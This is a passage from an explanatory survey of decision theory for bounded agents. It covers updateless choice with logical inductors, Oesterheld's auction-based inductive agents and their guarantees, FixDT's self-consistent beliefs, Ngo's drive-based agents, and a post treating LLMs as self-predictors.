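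For Bayesian reasoners, updateless decision theory offers a general solution. The agent picks the policy that looks best under its prior, the probabilities it held before it learned anything. An inductor's day-1 prices are useless as a prior because the criterion allows them to be almost anything. Garrabrant tried universal inductors, which form beliefs without seeing any proofs, and explained why they don't work in *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*. A sequence that follows the digits of π and then departs from them takes longer to describe than π itself, so a powerful universal inductor gives it very little probability. Its starting beliefs therefore already almost rule out any digits but the true ones.

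Work since 2024 has focused on how much an agent should let itself learn before it chooses. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case in which Omega returns every week to ask for 100 dollars, always based on the same digit of π. An agent that always acts on its prior pays forever to benefit a world that is mathematically impossible. The two-stage agent eventually stops because its early stage also keeps learning, but if the inductor knows the digit by day 30 and f is the base-2 logarithm, the agent pays for about a billion rounds first. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) also finds a tension between learning and requiring an agent to stay consistent with its earlier plans.

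In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) suggest that an agent should use what it has learned unless it has a good reason not to. In their example, you watch Omega toss a coin of unknown bias several times before the toss that counts. If Omega considers only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11, the point where the 10 dollars you may lose balance the 100 you may gain. If Omega's chance of rewarding you is instead your overall probability of paying, across everything you might have seen, you should always pay. Paying after a run of tosses with probability w costs at most 10w dollars in expectation and adds 100 × ½ × w, or 50w, to the expected reward.

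Applying this to an inductor requires specifying what it observes when it merely thinks for longer. Demski and colleagues treat its complete list of prices as the observation. But a sentence that states all of today's prices is longer than any sentence the inductor prices today, so the inductor can't reason about it. In unpublished work, Eisenstat assigns probabilities to these long sentences so that each day's change of prices becomes an ordinary Bayesian update on learning the new prices. His conditions need strengthening, because an inductor can satisfy them by being certain every day that its prices won't change. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would make updateless choice workable for such a reasoner, but they haven't proved it.

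Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on an earlier version, doubts that a general rule exists. In the discussion of his post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), he argues that letting your action depend on later information sometimes helps you respond well and sometimes lets other agents exploit you. Which effect is larger depends on the beliefs you start with, and you must decide whether to let your action depend on later information before you have the information that would improve those beliefs.

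One commenter preferred an agent that always updates on what it computes but never on what it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It would choose the best policy in the hidden-bit problem, where the bit is an observation. It would refuse to pay when Omega's coin is a digit it has computed, but the commenter accepted this loss because such cases seem rare. It would presumably also take the ten against a predictor it can simulate, because it computes the forecast itself. Soto replied that other agents might not respect this distinction, and that an agent that tries to make up the losses by committing in advance has to choose its commitments before it has thought much about them.

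## Do other theories of choice avoid the problem?

Every agent described so far needs estimates for actions it won't take, and its mistakes come from those estimates. One alternative is an agent that makes no such estimates and judges advice by the rewards it receives when following that advice. Another is an agent that has no separate step for choosing and treats an action as a belief that comes true because the agent holds it.

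### An agent that holds advice to its promises

Oesterheld developed the theory of advice with Demski and Vincent Conitzer. In each round t, their agent faces a decision problem, which is a finite list of options, and picks one. It also estimates the reward it is about to receive, e_t, and then receives the actual reward, r_t, which is between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given, and the agent cares only about the current round's reward.

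A hypothesis is a rule with the same two outputs. In each round it recommends an option and promises a reward h_t for taking it. The designer decides which hypotheses to include, for example all those that a computer can run within some time limit. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent for that set if it meets two conditions:

1. It doesn't overestimate in the long run. For every positive margin, the average of e_t − r_t over all rounds so far eventually stays below that margin.
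2. It tests hypotheses that promise more than it expects. If h_t is above e_t in infinitely many rounds, there must be a set of test rounds in which the agent took the recommended option. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of r_t − h_t over the tests so far, must go to minus infinity along the rounds in which it promises more.

An agent could meet either condition alone without learning anything. If it always estimated 0, it would never overestimate, and if it always estimated 1, no hypothesis could give a higher estimate.

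In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the five gives a reward of 0.5 and the ten gives 1. The hypothesis "take the ten, which gives 1" is correct every time the agent tests it, so its record stays at 0. The agent can therefore estimate less than 1 in only finitely many rounds. Since it doesn't overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, so the share of rounds in which it takes the ten must also approach 1.

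The rich trader kept A taking the five by betting that the ten was worthless. A hypothesis can't do this, because it predicts a payoff only for the option it recommends. To keep the agent taking the five, it would have to predict that the five pays as much as the ten, and that prediction would be wrong each time the agent took the five.

### One hypothesis on trial

Oesterheld proves that such agents exist by running an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its current wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over all rounds, but the average total handed out per round tends to zero.

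Suppose one hypothesis recommends taking the five but promises 16 dollars, while another recommends taking the ten and promises 10 dollars. A reward of 1 stands for 20 dollars. Both hypotheses start with 20 dollars and receive an allowance of 5/t dollars after round t.

| Round | Boaster's wealth | Boaster's bid | Honest bid | Agent takes | Boaster's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.00 | 16.00 | 10 | 5 | 14.00 |
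| 2 | 14.00 | 14.00 | 10 | 5 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 10 | 10 | 9.17 |
| 4 | 9.17 | 9.17 | 10 | 10 | 10.42 |
| 5 | 10.42 | 10.42 | 10 | 5 | 6.00 |

After each further win, the boaster has a little over 5 dollars left and must save nearly 5 more before it can outbid the honest hypothesis again. Its next wins come in rounds 13, 35, 95 and 258, with each round number about 2.7 times the previous one. In the first million rounds it wins 15 times, which costs the agent 75 dollars. Each win is a test that lowers the boaster's record by 11 dollars, because it promised 16 and the agent received 5. The record falls without limit, so the agent may keep estimating 10 dollars even though the boaster promises 16 in every round.

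The auction also limits overestimation. A hypothesis can't bid more than its wealth, so the agent's total estimates can exceed its total rewards by at most the starting wealth and allowances handed out so far. Averaged per round, that limit approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

### Who may foresee the tests?

The boaster's wins serve as exploration, since they make the agent take the five now and then. But they aren't random, and anyone who can run the auction can predict them. When A explored on a fixed schedule, the rich trader survived by staying out of the market on those days. A hypothesis could similarly try to avoid being tested by making large promises only in rounds when it can't afford to win. But its allowance would accumulate until it could afford any promise, and after that it could outpromise the agent only by winning and being tested.

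A hypothesis that could compute the agent's choice could still defeat the agent by recommending a different option in every round and promising a reward of 1. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never test the hypothesis. Oesterheld uses this argument to show that the agent can't run within the same time limit as the hypotheses it covers, provided it infinitely often has a real choice and an estimate below 1. The auction needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. The tests may therefore be predictable by the outside world but not by the hypotheses being tested.

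The promises matter because tests can be biased when their timing is predictable. Suppose an agent chooses between 3 and 4 dollars on odd days and between 6 and 9 dollars on even days. If it tests "take the larger bill" only on odd days and "take the smaller bill" only on even days, the first policy averages 4 dollars and the second 6, so an agent that compared averages would learn to take the smaller bill. A hypothesis that recommends the larger bill can promise 4 dollars on odd days and 9 on even days. The agent compares each reward with that day's promise, so it doesn't matter which days it uses for the tests. Choosing the test days at random, as in a randomised trial, would also remove the bias, but Oesterheld doesn't want a theory of rational choice to depend on a source of randomness that the environment can't predict.

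These agents still face one danger of exploration. Suppose pressing a button ends all rewards. If a hypothesis recommends pressing it and promises a reward of 1, an agent with a lower estimate must test the hypothesis by pressing the button.

### An option that pays only if the agent leaves it

In a problem that Oesterheld calls the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one option always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the safe option in this problem, and 0 otherwise. No deterministic agent that knows both options' values can always take the better one, because the risky option is worth 1 if the agent is going to take the safe option and 0 if it is going to take the risky one.

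A boundedly rational inductive agent never has to estimate the value of an option it doesn't take. The hypothesis "take the safe option, which pays 0.5" is correct in every test, so the agent's estimate must be at least 0.5 in all but finitely many rounds. The risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent can average 0.5 only by taking the safe option in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

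This is a case of a general theorem. Suppose that in every round t an efficient method can find an option and a number L_t such that taking the option gives the agent a reward of at least L_t. Then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of the L_t.

### Lotteries

The guarantee also covers options with unpredictable payoffs. If an option's payoffs are independent random draws with efficiently computable averages μ_t, then with probability 1 the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of the μ_t.

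A similar theorem covers payoffs that are fixed by a computation but look random. It requires the payoffs to be pseudorandom, with averages μ_t, against every method that runs within the agent's time limit. The limit has to be the agent's rather than the hypotheses' because the agent decides when to test, and if it could partly predict the payoffs, it might test mostly in rounds where they are low.

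Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a sure reward x_t and a bet that pays 1 if the binary digit of π at position 2^t is 1. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 earns about 500 over 1,000 tests, against a promised 490. Its record grows by about 10 per thousand tests, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The same holds for 0.499 and every other promise below one half. A hypothesis that promises 0.6 for the bet loses about 100 per thousand tests, and the agent may ignore it. If there is no shortcut for computing the digits, the agent learns to take the bet when x_t is below one half and the sure reward when it is above.

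Like the theorems about inductors, these concern only the long run.

### Newcomb's problem again

Oesterheld concludes from the guarantee theorem that these agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor always foresees the choice, a hypothesis that recommends one box and predicts a reward of a million is correct every time the agent tests it.

Oesterheld contrasts this with regret minimisation, a common standard for learning agents. Regret is the gap between what an agent earned and what the best of a set of strategies would have earned in the same rounds. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he described two boxes that each receive a million dollars for every percentage point of probability that the agent gives to the left box. The right box also gets one extra dollar. Each round, an agent that always takes the left box receives 100 million dollars but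 has a regret of one dollar, because the regret calculation holds the contents of the boxes fixed. An agent that always takes the right box receives one dollar and has no regret, so a regret minimiser learns to take the right box.

The conclusion about one box depends on a predictor that foresees the agent's tests as well as its usual choice. In Garrabrant's version, the agent can read the forecast q that it will take the five, and the ten is guaranteed to pay 10 + 1,000q dollars. A hypothesis can recommend the ten and promise exactly this amount, and its promise will always be kept. By the guarantee theorem, the agent must earn at least this much on average, which it can do only by taking the ten nearly always. These agents no longer misjudge actions they never take, but like A, they learn to take the ten when they can read the forecast.

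### Two such agents in a game

When two of these agents play a game against each other, many outcomes are possible. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee itself with one fixed move. Oesterheld proves that for any pattern of play in which each player averages strictly more than its maximin payoff, and for any sets of hypotheses, there are two agents that meet the standard and whose moves settle into frequencies as close to the pattern as one likes. The pattern may coordinate the players' moves. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. Conversely, if the hypotheses include at least the simplest deterministic ones, each agent averages at least its maximin payoff in the long run.

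In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0 dollars, the maximin payoff is 1 dollar, because a player who defects gets at least 1 dollar. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3 dollars, which is more than the maximin payoff, so there are agents that nearly always cooperate, even though each cares only about the current round.

The proof shows how cooperation survives testing. Suppose that in 96 per cent of rounds both agents cooperate and test nothing. In the other rounds one agent tests one of its two moves, and its opponent defects, the reply that hurts it most. Both agents always estimate their payoff at 2 dollars. The hypothesis that defecting pays 4 dollars is then tested only when the opponent also defects, so each test earns 1 dollar and lowers the hypothesis's record by 3. Each agent averages 2.94 dollars, which is above its estimate, so both meet the standard.

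Cooperation lasts here because the opponent knows when a test is under way. If the opponent kept cooperating during tests, defecting would earn the agent 4 dollars, and the agent would learn to defect, as A did against its imitator. The theorem also allows pairs in which each agent earns barely more than 1 dollar, so it gives no reason to expect any particular pair to cooperate.

### Choosing a belief about oneself

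Demski's FixDT, short for fixed-point decision theory, dates from 2023 and starts from a different place. Its agent begins with a function b instead of a set of probabilities. Given any complete set of probabilities p, the function returns the probabilities that would be correct if the agent believed p. For facts that don't depend on the agent's beliefs, b returns the same answer whatever p is. The agent must adopt a p for which

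b(p) = p,

since any other belief would refute itself. Among all the beliefs that pass, it adopts the one with the highest expected payoff. The function has to be continuous, so that Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one such belief.

FixDT does not need to treat actions separately. Suppose a machine reads the agent's probability p that it will take the ten. The machine hands over the five if p is below 0.45 and the ten if p is above 0.55, and in between the chance of the ten rises steadily from 0 to 1. The consistent values of p are 0, ½ and 1, as with the sentences that make themselves true, and their expected payoffs are $5, $7.50 and $10. A logical inductor could settle on any of the three, but a FixDT agent that knows how the machine works compares them and adopts 1.

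Unlike A, it also takes the five in the game that pays a bonus of 1,000 dollars times the agent's probability of taking the five, because it chooses its forecast along with its action. It gets 1,005 dollars if it is certain of taking the five and does so, but only 10 if it is certain of taking the ten and does so.

When the only consistent belief is a mixed one, the agent has no other to choose. If the machine is reversed, so that it hands over the five when p is high and the ten when p is low, only p = ½ is consistent, and the agent gets each bill half the time, however much it prefers the ten. In other problems the agent chooses a mixed belief over other consistent ones. If its body carries out each action with exactly the probability the agent gives it, every probability is consistent. In Death in Damascus, with Death waiting in the city the agent is more likely to visit, the agent's chance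 of survival is the probability that it goes to the other city. This is highest at one half, so the agent chooses to believe it is equally likely to go to either city.

### Learning which beliefs are consistent

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how the world responds to its beliefs. If it has to learn this, it faces the same problem as with untaken actions, because it can observe what happens under the belief it adopts but not what would have happened under another.

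Suppose the agent mixes two hypotheses about the first machine, the true one and a false one, b(p) = p/2, which halves whatever probability the agent gives the ten. If the false hypothesis has 80 per cent of the weight, a belief of 1 is no longer consistent, since the mixture maps it to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The only consistent belief left is 0, so the agent adopts it and receives the five. Both hypotheses predicted this, so their weights don't change, and the false hypothesis, like the rich trader, never loses anything for its error. This can happen whenever the false hypothesis has more than about 62 per cent of the weight.

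Exploration doesn't fit easily into the theory either. To try out the belief that it will take the ten, the agent would have to adopt a belief that is inconsistent according to its own mixture.

Some consistent beliefs are easier to learn than others. If the agent's probability for the ten is 0.9, the first machine hands over the ten every time, so the evidence favours hypotheses that raise the probability further. If it is 0.52, the machine hands over the ten 70 per cent of the time, which also pushes the probability up. The agent's probability therefore tends to move away from ½ and towards 0 or 1. With the reversed machine, the evidence favours a lower probability at 0.52 and a higher one at 0.48, so the agent can learn the mixed belief of ½. If the machine hands over the ten with exactly the agent's probability, the outcomes don't push the probability in either direction. How good a belief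 is doesn't affect whether the agent can learn it, and the best one may be one that the agent's probability moves away from.

### Drives in place of a maximum

Richard Ngo, in *agents as webs of beliefs*, accepts that an action is a belief that an outside mechanism makes true, as when the nervous system moves an arm in response to "I will move my arm". He objects to how FixDT chooses among such beliefs. The agent has to find every consistent set of beliefs and choose the best one, which is a huge search, and Ngo argues that choosing this way brings back the five-and-ten problem.

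Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, offers another way to choose actions, which is to treat a goal as a belief held at an artificially high probability. In Ngo's example, a runner has a 36 per cent chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4 per cent chance if she doesn't. She gives herself a 25 per cent chance of training, so her chance of winning is 12 per cent. If she raises her probability of winning to 28 per cent and leaves the two conditional probabilities alone, her probability of training has to rise to 75 per cent. That is an improvement, but someone who wants to win should simply train. If she raised her probability of winning above 36 per cent, no probability of training would fit, and she would have to distort her other beliefs.

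Ngo proposes instead that a goal exerts a slight upward force, a "drive", on the probability of winning. Evidence fixes the chance of winning at 36 per cent with training and 4 per cent without, but it does not fix the probability of training, because whatever value the agent assigns comes true. Even a weak drive can therefore push that probability to nearly 1, which raises the chance of winning to about 36 per cent. He would define a fully rational agent as the limit in which the drives become vanishingly weak, so that they no longer distort the agent's other beliefs.

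With the first machine, a weak drive isn't enough. If an agent is sure of the five, the drive may raise its probability for the ten to 2 per cent, but the machine still gives it the five, and that evidence lowers the probability again. The agent would need to raise the probability above one half to reach the better belief. Ngo acknowledges that his agents might get stuck in a poor equilibrium because, unlike FixDT agents, they can't jump to the best one. He tentatively proposes letting the agent explore hypothetical beliefs without interference from those it already holds. With the reversed machine, a weak drive would shift the probability only slightly from one half. Ngo suggests that a decision problem might count as fair only if the world cooperates with the agent's beliefs, which would rule this machine out.

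*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, written in the MATS research programme with Ngo as mentor, defines actions and goals for a system that only predicts, and applies the definitions to large language models. Actions are among the beliefs that become more likely to be true when the system holds them. Goals are beliefs that the system considers probable and that depend on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal for someone about to pick up a glass of water. "The sun will rise" isn't, because it doesn't depend on the person's actions, and "I will freeze" isn't, because it is unlikely.

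"I will be hydrated" also becomes more likely when the person believes it. To separate actions from their consequences, the post defines actions as the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs through which the system's other beliefs influence its body or machinery. This set includes grabbing the glass but not being hydrated. The definition of a goal also leaves out ambitions that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal. The post treats these as biases in favour of a belief, strong enough that other beliefs, such as those about diet and exercise, adjust to fit it.

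These definitions don't select the best consistent belief. The post suggests using a logical inductor as the predictor, with its traders' unequal budgets as the biases. A rich enough trader can then keep the agent taking the five, as before. The reversed machine is a harder case for the definition of an action. There, believing "I will take the ten" makes the agent less likely to take it, so taking the ten doesn't count as an action, even though the agent's belief determines which bill it gets.
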